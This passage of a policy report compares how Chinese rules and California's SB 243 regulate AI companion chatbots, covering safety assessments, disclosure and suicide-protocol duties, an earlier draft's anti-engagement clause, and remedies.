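Providers must also submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover how training data is processed and how long people use the service, which could lead officials to ask about rewards. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation endangers life and has harmful consequences. The authorities' power to order a provider to stop the service is a stronger deterrent.

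California's SB 243, which the governor approved in October 2025, regulates only what the product does. The enacted text, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires operators to do the following:

- disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, with referrals to crisis services;
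- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break;
- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images, and encouragement of sexual conduct, from those minors;
- report their crisis referrals and suicide protocols to the state each year from July 2027.

An operator could meet all these duties with notices and filters while training the chatbot to maximise retention.

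An earlier version of the bill would have gone further. *Companion chatbots* (2025), an April analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, describes a duty to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The bill also targeted rewards given to users at unpredictable intervals, as in a slot machine, and required outside audits of compliance. This version still regulated the chatbot's behaviour rather than its training, but it would have made training for engagement legally risky, since a chatbot trained that way may learn to encourage more use. The enacted law contains neither the engagement rule nor the audits. The committee had warned that the bill raised free-speech questions.

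California also has an addictive-feeds law that restricts services that use information about a person to select media for them. It comes closer to regulating an optimisation method, because it covers how a service chooses what to show. But it applies to media that users create or share, so it probably doesn't cover a chatbot's own replies. A court had also blocked the law by the time of the committee's analysis.

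SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Someone who became dependent on a chatbot that displayed every required notice would have to rely on other laws.
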